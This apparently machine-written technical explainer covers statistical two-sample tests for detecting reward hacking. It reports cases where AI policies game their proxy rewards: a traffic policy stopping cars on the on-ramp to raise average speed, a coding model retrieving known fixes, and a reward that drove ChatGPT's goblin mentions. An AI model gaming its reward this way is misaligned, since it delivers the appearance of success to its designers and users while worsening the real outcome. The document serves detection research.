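# Using two-sample tests between optimized and demonstrated outcomes to detect reward hacking

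## Reward hacking and the idea of comparing outcomes with demonstrations

Reward hacking is a failure of optimization in which a system scores well on a measure of success but does badly at what the measure stands for. It arises mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts toward actions that earn higher rewards. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train on a substitute. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code.

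One proposed way to detect reward hacking without access to the designers' real objective is to compare a sample of outcomes that people demonstrated or approved with a sample of outcomes from the trained system. A two-sample test checks whether the two samples come from the same distribution, and the method raises an alarm if the test detects a difference.

### A highway merge

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built a traffic simulation in which cars join a highway from an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controls most of the cars. A trained policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) controls the rest, using the positions and speeds of nearby cars to set acceleration.

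The designers want short commutes. This objective is the true reward, which designers usually cannot observe during training outside a simulator. The policy maximizes average speed, which is the proxy reward. A proxy can be a handwritten formula, as here, or an estimate from a model trained on human judgments. The reference policy, which generates the demonstrated outcomes, is ordinary human-like driving.

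A hypothetical example shows how the proxy reward, average speed, can improve while the average commute gets worse. Suppose twenty cars are on the highway, one waits on the ramp, and everyone has two kilometres to go. If the ramp car merges, the twenty slow to 22 metres per second and the merging car travels at 20, for an average of 21.9. If it stops on the ramp, the twenty stay at 25 and the average over all twenty-one cars rises to 23.8. But once the person on the ramp has waited a little over five minutes, the group's average commute is longer than if the car had merged. Larger policies in the simulator learned to stop on the ramp in this way.

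### What counts as a hack

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, and it is very strict. Two reward functions are hackable if there is any pair of policies such that moving from one to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable, but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). The paper proves that if policies can randomize freely, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. Because the definition covers nearly every proxy, it is not much help in deciding when to worry.

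Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore tie the definition to a reference policy. They require, to begin with, that the proxy be a reasonable one: across the states and actions that the reference policy visits, proxy and true reward must have a correlation above zero. This excludes perverse cases such as maximizing the negative of the true reward, where things go badly but no sensible proxy has failed. Hacking then occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy collects less true reward than the reference policy does. Write J(π, R) for the average reward R that policy π collects, with later rewards discounted. The condition is

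J(optimized policy, true reward) < J(reference policy, true reward).

The correlation requirement matches how people obtain proxies. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) describes the reference policy as the behavior a designer had in mind while writing the reward, or the behavior that produced the data for learning it. For example, average speed is a good proxy for traffic flow as long as cars are driven the way people normally drive.

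How two quantities correlate depends a good deal on whose behavior is measured. In the merging task, Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between average speed and short commutes under human-like driving, but Pan and colleagues found a negative one over whole runs of policies taken from early and late in training.

The threshold for hacking also depends on the reference policy. A policy that drives slightly better than humans is not hacking, even if it falls far short of the best possible driving. With a worse reference policy, the same driving that counted as hacking before may no longer count.

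Everyday usage is looser. In a late-2025 page on models that cheat in evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, uses "reward hacking" for training that converges on unintended solutions with a high reward, and Rogero uses it similarly. Rogero cites an audit by the coding company Cursor in which a model classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful fixes on a programming benchmark as retrieving a known solution instead of deriving one. This is plainly reward hacking in the loose sense, but whether it meets the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues depends on what the true reward is (working code, or the ability to work out a fix) and on how a reference policy would have done. Their narrower definition suits two-sample testing better because it already includes a comparison with a reference.

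### Why a comparison might work

People fit and check a reward estimate on familiar outcomes, so they tend to catch its mistakes there, and the remaining mistakes are mostly about unfamiliar outcomes. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate this with the trolley problem. In ordinary railway situations, one track is empty or the train is already on the track with fewer people. A consequentialist and a deontologist agree about what to do in all of these situations, so a reward learned from such situations cannot determine whether to divert a train from several people onto one.

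Optimization selects outcomes with high estimates, and an outcome can get a high estimate because it is good or because it is overrated. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes strong optimization as pushing language models' outputs into regions that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial features dominate the score. In the highway example, the unfamiliar region includes stopping indefinitely on an on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

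Limiting how much likelier optimization makes any outcome also limits the proxy's average error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, considers a "trusted" distribution of outcomes on which the proxy's average error is at most c. Suppose no outcome is more than k times as likely under the optimized policy as under the trusted distribution. Each outcome's contribution to the average error then grows by a factor of at most k, so the optimized policy's average error is at most k × c. For example, choosing at random among the best-scoring 1% of trusted outcomes gives k = 100. If the demonstrations serve as the trusted distribution, an average error above k × c therefore requires some outcomes to be more than k times as common under the optimized policy as among the demonstrations. If such outcomes make up enough of the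 sample, a two-sample test should detect the difference.

This argument has gaps, because a hack does not need to produce unfamiliar outcomes. If the proxy equals the true value plus noise, choosing the candidate with the highest score partly selects for favorable noise, even when every candidate is ordinary. *Embedded Agency* calls this regressional Goodhart and gives the example of a basketball team drafted on height alone, whose players will be less exceptional in skill than in height. It uses the term extremal Goodhart for optimization that leaves the range where the correlation held, and only this kind produces unfamiliar outcomes.

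Optimization does not find every large error either. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient training, the usual method for language models, in a simplified setting with one prompt and exact gradients. They prove that when rewards are wrong only on outputs the starting policy almost never produces, the trained policy stays close to the one that correct rewards would have produced. The probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time, so longer runs are less protected. This suggests that the worrying errors are on outcomes rare enough to have escaped checking but common enough for training to sample.

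### Three claims behind one alarm

When an alarm goes off, it is easy to slide between claims of quite different strength:

- The outcomes differ. Ramp cars stand still more often than they do under human driving.
- They differ where the estimate is wrong. Average speed overrates exactly those runs in which ramp cars stand still.
- The true reward fell. Commutes are longer than under human driving.

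Two samples of outcomes can provide evidence only that the outcomes differ. To show that they differ where the reward estimate is wrong, someone has to check the estimate on the new outcomes. Reddy and colleagues do something close to this when they search for behavior with the highest predicted reward and ask the user to label it, expecting some of it to be bad. To show that the true reward fell, someone has to measure it, or a trustworthy substitute, for both policies.

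In practice, optimized outcomes can differ from demonstrated ones where the reward estimate is wrong without being lower in quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a reward model that credits long answers because informative answers happen to be long. Selecting on that score produces longer answers that are no better, but not necessarily worse. Shang and colleagues show that some reward errors even speed up the rise in true reward. For instance, underrating a mediocre answer can keep training from settling on it.

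OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case in which the evidence for each claim arrived separately. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which showed that the outputs had changed. A later audit compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words, and found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the creature versions higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This ties the shift to a particular reward, and it is decent evidence of an error, since nobody had intended to reward mentions of goblins. OpenAI says some people find the habit delightful and others find it annoying, but it gives no measurement of harm, so it is unclear whether users were worse off.

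### Four cases

Crossing the question of whether a hack took place with the question of whether the comparison picks anything up gives four cases.

| | The samples differ detectably | The samples look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Hack with shift: ramp cars stand still in run after run | Hack without visible shift: ramp cars get stuck for hours, but in one run out of a hundred |
| No reward hacking | Benign shift: cars open larger gaps and merging gets smoother | No change: the policy drives as people do |

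The alarm is useful to the extent that real systems either hack the reward and shift the outcomes, or do neither. It misleads when outcomes shift without a hack, or when a hack causes no detectable shift. For example, if the ramp jams in one run out of a hundred, a tester who looks at fifty runs has about a 61% chance of seeing no jam, even though hours of waiting in the rare bad run can easily make the average commute much worse.

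A benign shift can be either benign novelty or a spurious shift. Benign novelty is a real change in behavior that leaves the true reward unchanged or higher, like the larger gaps. A spurious shift is a difference caused by something other than the reward. In the goblin case, a change in how often people used the Nerdy personality could have caused one, because that personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. If its share of responses had doubled, overall mentions would have risen by about two thirds with no change in any model.

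A policy that is simply bad does not fit neatly in the table. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (2026), an experiment on a small language model that plays the word game Wordle, sorts policies by whether proxy and true reward each rose or fell, which gives bad policies their own category, where both fell. Such a policy may well set off the alarm, and it deserves attention, but it has not exploited anything. The experiment does not cover the hack without visible shift. It includes no hacking policy that stays within familiar behavior, and it leaves open whether one can exist in that setting.

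### What to compare, and with what

Human demonstrations are the natural comparison sample, though even the merging example uses a model of human driving instead of people. For language models, the usual substitute is the output of a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which has been trained to imitate example responses but not yet optimized against a reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses SFT outputs as its comparison sample for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which optimizes a model against a reward model trained on people's preferences. Pan and colleagues use a trusted policy, which people have verified to earn acceptable but not maximal true reward. The Wordle experiment uses logs of games played by an earlier policy.

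Any of these can have flaws, and the test measures only departure from the sample. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that already mentioned goblins and gremlins. A test comparing GPT-5.5 with a model that had learned from that data could have missed much of its habit of mentioning these creatures.

The tester also has to choose a level at which to compare. The narrowest is the action in a given state. In the traffic task, Pan and colleagues take the state the unknown policy has reached every ten steps and compute the distance between its distribution of accelerations and the trusted policy's distribution in the same state. They then summarize those distances over the run, for example by their mean.

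Small differences in action can add up, however. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes. A policy that tends to give only slightly less insulin than the reference looks similar when individual actions are compared, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prefer to compare how often each policy reaches each state and takes each action there. For a chatbot that gives one response to one prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent, and only the final output is left to compare.

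The comparison can also use a model's internal representations of the outputs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* maps each response to a compressed representation inside the reward model and flags responses whose representations are far from those of most SFT responses. This comparison cannot detect differences in information that the representation discards.

### The statistical vocabulary

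A two-sample test starts from the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. It computes one number from the samples, then the probability of getting a number at least that extreme if the null hypothesis were true. If that probability is below a threshold, commonly 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis and flags possible reward hacking.

The false alarm rate is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and the threshold sets it. This rate applies to each test separately, so someone who tests twenty independent samples from an unchanged policy at 5% has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the distributions differ. It grows with the sample size and the size of the difference, so failing to reject on a small sample is weak evidence that the distributions are the same.

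Both terms concern whether the distributions differ. An alarm triggered by larger gaps and smoother merging is therefore a correct rejection in the statistical sense, and a false alarm only if the goal is to detect reward hacking.

For that person the more relevant number is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a random hacked case a higher score than a random benign one. With ten hacked and ten benign policies there are a hundred pairs; if the hacked policy scores higher in 75 of them, the AUROC is 75%. Random scoring gives 50% on average. Computing AUROC requires labels identifying the hacks, so somebody must already have measured the true reward. If a test rejects for every policy that training has altered but scores the hacked ones no higher than the benign ones, it has a power of 100% and an AUROC of 50%.

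## How the tests work: classifiers, kernels, density ratios and outlier scores

The oldest two-sample tests compare one number per outcome. In the merging task, for example, a tester could record each run's average speed and use a t-test to check whether the mean differs between human-like driving and the trained policy. This test detects only a change in average speed. A hack may change something that nobody thought to record, so it helps to compare whole outcomes, such as complete driving runs or responses.

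*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviews 118 methods for comparing datasets with many features. Many of these methods are based on classifiers, many on kernels and many on density ratios. Outlier scores, which are given to single outcomes, come mostly from research on detecting unusual inputs to neural networks.

### Classifier two-sample tests

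A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) turns the comparison into a prediction problem. If a program can tell which policy produced an outcome more often than chance would allow, the policies produce different outcomes. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of demonstrated and optimized outcomes. Label the demonstrated ones 0 and the optimized ones 1.
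2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that an outcome has label 1.
4. Predict a label for each held-out outcome (1 if the probability is above one half) and compute the share of correct predictions.
5. Work out how likely such an accuracy would be if both samples came from the same distribution.

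The held-out set is needed because a flexible classifier can memorize the labels of its training outcomes.

If the distributions are the same, each held-out prediction is right with probability one half, like a coin flip. With n held-out outcomes, the accuracy is then approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). Suppose a classifier gets 116 of 200 held-out outcomes right, or 58%. The standard deviation under the null hypothesis is √(1/800), about 0.035, so the accuracy is 0.08/0.035 = 2.26 standard deviations above chance (before rounding). The one-sided p-value is about 0.012, and the test rejects at the 5% level. (Exact coin-flip probabilities give 0.014.)

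The accuracy also measures how far apart the distributions are. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, relate it to the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event:

TV = 2 × (best possible accuracy − 1/2).

For example, suppose ramp cars jam in 30% of the optimized runs and never under human-like driving, and the runs are otherwise alike. The best classifier labels jammed runs "optimized" and all others "demonstrated". It is right about every demonstrated run and 30% of the optimized ones, which makes 65% overall, and TV is 0.3. A trained classifier can at most match the best one, so its true accuracy gives a lower bound on TV. An accuracy of 58% would put TV at 0.16 or more. But 58% measured on 200 outcomes is uncertain. Its one-sided 95% lower confidence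 limit is about 52%, which only supports a TV of at least 0.045, so the difference in the worked example is statistically significant but might still be small.

### Power, and how to spend the data

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive an approximate formula for power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, then

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and z is the cutoff for the chosen false alarm rate, 1.645 for 5%. With 200 held-out outcomes, a classifier with a true accuracy of 58% gives a power of about 73%, and one with 55% gives only 41%. At 52% accuracy, the tester would need around 3,900 held-out outcomes to reach a power of 80%.

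Both ε and n depend on how the tester splits the data. More training data usually makes the classifier more accurate but leaves fewer outcomes to test on. Suppose there are 600 outcomes, and the classifier reaches 55% accuracy after training on 200 of them, 58% after 400 and 58.5% after 500. The power is then 64%, 73% and 52%, so moving the last hundred outcomes from testing to training lowers it. Choosing a classifier involves a similar trade-off, because a simple one learns from little data but misses complicated differences, while a flexible one can detect them but needs more data.

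Cross-fitting, which holds out each part of the data in turn, can soften the trade-off. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) applies it to classifier tests. Because the training sets overlap, the predictions are no longer independent, so the simple coin-flip calculation does not apply and the paper uses a more elaborate theory.

Unequal sample sizes cause a different problem. Demonstrations are often scarce, but anyone with access to a trained policy can draw more outcomes from it. With 50 demonstrations and 5,000 optimized outcomes, a classifier that labels every outcome "optimized" is right 99% of the time, even though it can't tell the two groups apart. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, compute the error rate separately for each class and average the two, which gives this classifier an error of 50%.

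That corrects the statistic, but the larger sample still dominates training, and Zhou and Yu find that the test loses power as a result. They cut the larger sample into blocks about the size of the smaller one and train a separate classifier on each block together with the same demonstrations. They then combine the p-values using a rule that accounts for the shared demonstrations, so the extra optimized outcomes add evidence.

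### What a high or low accuracy can mean

An accuracy near 50% can mean that the distributions are the same or that the classifier is poor. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher et al., 2024) gives an example where the best possible accuracy was 65%, but a neural network scored about 50% when it had either too few training samples or too few hidden units.

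A classifier's accuracy can approach 100% even when no single feature has changed much. Suppose every feature shifts by a quarter of its standard deviation and the features are independent. A classifier can then reach at most 55% accuracy with one feature, 89% with a hundred and 99% with four hundred. A long response has many features, so a near-perfect classifier does not imply a dramatic change in behavior.

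The features also need to be relevant. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared real photographs with the output of several image generators. On raw pixels, every test could tell real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the generated ones contained faint checkerboard patterns. When they instead compared features from a network trained to recognize objects, the tests gave different values for different generators, and they thought the rankings good enough to help choose between generators. If a tester compares raw text, a phrase that a language model uses often could have the same effect as the checkerboard patterns.

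### Using scores instead of labels

Accuracy discards information because it depends only on whether each score is above or below one half. Suppose a classifier scores every outcome above one half, with most optimized outcomes near 0.7 and most demonstrated outcomes near 0.6. It labels everything "optimized" and its accuracy is 50%, even though the scores separate the samples well. Accuracy also gives a score of 0.51 the same weight as a score of 0.99, which makes the statistic noisier.

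A simple alternative is to compare the average score in the two samples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, tried both labels and scores on four benchmark problems, and using scores raised the average power from 55% to 66%. But on particle physics data with 5,000 samples, labels had a power of 59%, against 45% for scores.

Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, use the average squared distance of the scores from one half. Working with scientific simulators, they test whether a model is accurate for one particular observation. They train a single classifier on many pairs of inputs and outputs, then evaluate its scores on the model's outputs with that observation as input. The same approach should work for language models, with prompts as inputs and responses as outputs. A tester could then look for a difference on one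 prompt without training a new classifier for it.

*Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026; first released in 2025) uses only the order of the scores. For each optimized outcome, the tester draws a fresh set of demonstrated outcomes, called a calibration set, and scores them with the same classifier. The tester then converts the optimized outcome's rank among them to a number between 0 and 1. If the distributions are the same, every rank is equally likely, so over many optimized outcomes these numbers should be spread evenly. A standard test of uniformity checks whether they are.

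This fixes the false alarm rate exactly, at any sample size and for any classifier, even a weak or biased one, as long as the classifier was trained on other data and the optimized outcome is interchangeable with the calibration outcomes under the null hypothesis.

The guarantee for power is looser. Bansal and colleagues prove that, with enough calibration outcomes and few near-ties, errors in the classifier shift the average rank by at most on the order of ε^(2/3). Here ε is the typical error in the density ratio that the classifier implies, not the accuracy advantage in the power formula. The test therefore loses power gradually as the classifier's error grows. If the classifier's scores do not separate the samples at all, ranking cannot help. When Bansal and colleagues rotated the classifier's decision boundary by 90 degrees in one example, the test rejected 5% of the time, which is the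 false alarm rate.

An astronomy experiment compared the ordinary accuracy test with the conformal test, using a trained classifier weakened by blending its parameters with random ones. With an 80% random blend, the accuracy test detected a biased model in 40% of trials and the conformal test in 86%. At 90% random, the conformal test had little advantage, detecting the biased model in 16% of trials compared with 14% for the accuracy test.

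The exact version also needs many demonstrated outcomes. Testing 1,000 optimized outcomes with 50 calibration outcomes for each takes 50,000. That is manageable if the reference policy is a model, but hardly if the demonstrations come from people. Bansal and colleagues also offer a version that reuses one calibration set, but its false alarm rate is guaranteed only approximately, for large samples.

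### Maximum mean discrepancy

Kernel tests can compare samples without training a classifier. They describe each outcome by some features, average the features over each sample, and measure the distance between the two averages. Bischoff and colleagues explain this starting from simple cases. If the only feature is a number x, the distance is the difference in means. Adding x² makes the comparison sensitive to differences in variance as well. Higher powers would capture further aspects of the distributions, but a complete comparison would need infinitely many.

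A kernel avoids listing the features. It is a function k(x, y) that returns a similarity between two outcomes, and for suitable kernels this equals the inner product of their feature lists, even infinite ones. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(distance between x and y)² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical outcomes and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is then

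MMD² = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity across the samples.

With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives a version of the MMD estimate for samples of unequal size.

For example, suppose the ramp car waits 0 and 1 minutes in two human-like runs, and 3 and 4 minutes in two optimized runs. With σ equal to one minute, the similarity within each sample is 0.61, and the average similarity across the samples is 0.04. The estimate of MMD² is 0.61 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.04, which is about 1.13 when calculated from the unrounded similarities.

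To decide whether that is large, the tester uses a permutation test. If the samples come from the same distribution, the labels should not matter, so the tester repeatedly reassigns them at random and recalculates MMD². The p-value is the share of reassignments that give a value at least as large as the original. There are only three ways to divide four runs into two pairs, and the other two give −0.65 and −0.48. The original value is the largest, but the p-value is still 1/3. With two runs on each side, no difference could reach the 5% level. With four on each side, there are 35 possible divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is just under 3%.

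MMD is close to zero if the width σ is tiny, because each outcome is then similar only to itself, or if σ is huge, because all outcomes are then similar. People often set σ to the median distance between outcomes. For text, string kernels measure similarity by counting shared fragments.

A single kernel width can be wrong for complicated data, where the important differences may be small in some regions and large in others. Liu and colleagues therefore train a neural network to produce the features. They split the data, use one part to find the kernel with the largest ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation (which approximately maximizes the test's power), and run the permutation test on the other part.

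In a comparison of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect more images of the same kind, the learned kernel detected a difference in 74% of trials. Classifier accuracy detected one in 45%, and a Gaussian kernel with an optimized width in 32%. The learned kernel does better partly because training fixes only its features, so the held-out outcomes still help determine which combination of features separates the samples, whereas a classifier's decision rule is fixed after training.

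The C2ST is nearly a special case of MMD. The connection uses a kernel that equals 1/4 when a classifier labels both outcomes "optimized" and 0 otherwise. Let a be the share of optimized outcomes that get this label and b the share of demonstrated outcomes that do. The average similarity is a²/4 within the optimized sample, b²/4 within the demonstrated sample and ab/4 across them, so MMD² = (a − b)²/4 and MMD is half the difference between a and b. The classifier's accuracy is 1/2 + (a − b)/2. MMD with this kernel therefore equals the distance of the accuracy from one half, as Liu and colleagues prove. The two methods still differ in training, because people usually train classifiers to predict labels well, while Liu and colleagues train kernels for test power.

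MMD can also compare rewards instead of outcomes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses it to compare the distribution of proxy rewards with that of rewards from a "gold" model, which stands in for the true reward. This is closer to measuring the error in the proxy itself, but designers rarely have a gold model outside an experiment.

### Density ratios

The density ratio of an outcome is how many times as likely it is under the optimized policy as under the reference policy. It is more informative than an overall test result because it varies from outcome to outcome, and a classifier provides an estimate of it without further training.

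Suppose a tester mixes equal numbers of demonstrated and optimized outcomes. By Bayes' rule, the probability η that a given outcome is an optimized one is its density under the optimized policy divided by the sum of its densities under both. Rearranging gives

density ratio = η / (1 − η).

A score of 0.8 therefore means that the outcome is about four times as likely under the optimized policy as in the demonstrations. A logistic classifier computes the logarithm of these odds before converting it to a probability, so its raw output estimates the log density ratio. *Systematic Evaluation of Generative Machine Learning Capability to Simulate Distributions of Observables* (2023) gives this derivation and uses it to check simulated particle collisions. If the samples differ in size, the odds need correcting. With ten optimized outcomes for every demonstrated one, the odds are divided by ten,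 so a score of 0.8 means a density ratio of 0.4.

The ratio is just the odds, so existing classification algorithms can learn it, as *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) notes. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) proves that logistic regression gives the right ratio if both distributions belong to the same exponential family, a class that includes many textbook distributions. The paper also shows that, in general, if a classifier's loss is close to the best possible, the two distributions it implies are close to the real ones. They are close only on average, so the estimated ratio can still be far off for rare outcomes. If the tester can read the probabilities that two language models assign to a response, dividing one by the other gives the ratio without a classifier.

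Averaging the ratios in different ways gives two common measures of distance:

- KL divergence is the average log ratio over optimized outcomes. *Conditional deep surrogate models for stochastic, high-dimensional, and multi-fidelity systems* (2019) estimates it from a classifier in this way.
- Chi-squared divergence is the average ratio over optimized outcomes, minus one.

Suppose ramp cars jam in 30% of optimized runs and 1% of human-like runs. A jammed run has a ratio of 30, and a normal run has a ratio of 70/99, or about 0.71. KL divergence is 0.3 × ln 30 + 0.7 × ln 0.71, which is about 0.78. Chi-squared divergence is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 0.71 − 1, which is about 8.5. Nearly all of the chi-squared value comes from the jams, because it uses the ratio without taking the logarithm, which gives large ratios much more weight.

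The ratios also help locate the difference, which an overall p-value does not. Lu and colleagues average the classifier's scores over each outcome's nearest neighbors and identify neighborhoods where the average reliably differs from one half. A person could then check whether the proxy reward overrates the outcomes in those neighborhoods.

### Importance weights and effective sample size

Density ratios can also reweight one sample to resemble the other. Suppose someone has measured commutes in 1,000 human-like runs. Multiplying each commute by its run's density ratio, called an importance weight, and averaging the results estimates the average commute under the trained policy without measuring any of that policy's commutes. The method assumes that everything the trained policy does also occurs, at least occasionally, in human-like driving. If the ratios come from a summary of each run,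 runs with the same summary must also have the same average commute under both policies.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) expresses this loss of precision as an effective sample size, which is the actual sample size divided by (chi-squared divergence + 1). In the example, 1,000 human-like runs have an effective sample size of about 1,000/9.5, or 105. It is this small because only about ten of the runs contain a jam, and those ten carry 30% of the total weight.

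The paper also cites an inequality that chi-squared divergence plus one is at least e^KL, so if KL divergence is 5, the effective sample size is at most 1/148 of the actual one. *Importance Sampling* (2015) concludes that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with KL divergence. Reweighting demonstrations is therefore practical for a lightly optimized policy but soon becomes impractical as optimization continues.

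In practice, people compute the effective sample size from the weights, as the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that this always lies between 1 and the actual sample size, and treats a low value as a warning. But a high value can be misleading. If a tester has only 100 human-like runs, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains a jam. All the weights are then equal and the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, but the weighted average leaves out jams. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) cautions that effective sample size cannot fully describe how well the method estimates any particular quantity.

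Weights can also help remove a spurious shift. To compare versions of a self-driving car that were tested in different traffic, Lu and colleagues reweight the test scenarios to match, so that a version does not look better just because it met easier situations. To stop a few scenarios from dominating, they cap the weights and apply them only in the regions where they detected a difference. A tester could reweight prompts in the same way if two language models had answered different mixes of them.

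### Outlier scores for single outcomes

An outlier score measures how unusual one outcome is relative to the demonstrated ones. The most common is the Mahalanobis distance. The tester represents each outcome as a list of numbers x, often taken from inside a neural network, and calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the demonstrated outcomes. The squared distance is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

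The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) explains that the advantage of Mahalanobis distance over ordinary distance is that it uses this information.

For example, suppose faster drivers usually leave larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.8 between speed and gap. A driver whose speed and gap are both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a D² of 2.5. One who is equally fast but leaves a gap 1.5 standard deviations below average has a D² of 22.5, because the combination is unusual even though neither value is unusual on its own.

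If the demonstrated outcomes follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. The p-value is the probability of a D² at least as large as the one observed. With two features, it is about 0.29 for the first driver and 0.00001 for the second. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* calculates this p-value for each response of a language model.

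The normality assumption often fails. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) calls it the method's major limitation and describes an alternative using the distance to the k-th nearest demonstrated outcome. Another option is to keep the Mahalanobis distance but drop the chi-squared formula. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) compares each distance with the distances of known in-distribution examples. If 4 out of 999 held-out demonstrated outcomes are at least as far away as the new one, its p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. This controls false alarms whatever the shape of the distribution.

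The covariance matrix can also be hard to estimate. With 1,000 features it has about half a million separate entries, and with fewer outcomes than features the estimate has no inverse. Researchers in medical imaging reduce the number of features by averaging neighboring ones, as described in *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). Any distance score works only if unusual outcomes are far away in the chosen representation. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) states this assumption explicitly.

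### Whole samples and single outcomes

Outlier scores and two-sample tests can give different results. Suppose ramp cars stop in 10% of human-like runs and 30% of optimized runs. An outlier score may not flag any of these stops, because each one is familiar, but a classifier can reach 60% accuracy and a two-sample test can detect the change. Now suppose the only difference is that one optimized run in 1,000 contains something bizarre. An outlier score can flag that run, but even the best classifier would be only 50.05% accurate, and no realistic two-sample test would detect so small a difference.

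An outlier score can also miss a policy whose outcomes are too typical. With 100 features, the average D² of demonstrated outcomes is about 100. A policy that always produces the exact average of the demonstrations has a D² of zero, so it looks less suspicious than any real demonstration, even though a classifier could easily tell its outcomes from the demonstrated ones.

A tester can turn outlier scores into a test of the whole sample by counting the flagged outcomes. A 5% threshold flags some outcomes even from an unchanged policy, and it should flag about 10 of 200. If it flags 20, the count is 3.2 standard deviations too high, which is good evidence of a shift toward unusual outcomes.

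| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2ST with accuracy | Both samples, split for training and testing | A p-value, and a lower bound on TV | A weak classifier gives 50% accuracy despite a real difference |
| Conformal C2ST | A classifier and, for the exact version, many extra demonstrated outcomes | A p-value with an exact false alarm rate | No power if the scores rank both samples alike |
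| MMD | Both samples and a kernel; a learned kernel also needs training data | A distance, and a p-value from permutations | A badly chosen kernel makes different samples look similar |
| Density ratio | A well-calibrated classifier, or both policies' probabilities | A ratio for each outcome; KL and chi-squared divergence; importance weights | Large errors on outcomes that are rare or missing in one sample |
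| Mahalanobis distance | Demonstrated outcomes and a numerical representation | A score and p-value for each outcome | Misses familiar outcomes that have become more common |

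## Why successful optimization triggers the test even when nothing is wrong

All of these methods check whether two policies produce the same outcomes, and successful training changes those outcomes. Testers should therefore expect a rejection when they compare a well-trained policy with its reference policy, whether or not the trained policy hacks its reward. For one simple kind of optimization, a short calculation gives the exact size of the difference.

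### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n selection draws n outcomes from the reference policy, scores them with the proxy reward and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't change the policy. Even so, when OpenAI tried it on WebGPT, an early model that answered questions by browsing the web, choosing the best of 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning. Even choosing the best of 4 significantly increased human preference for the answers.

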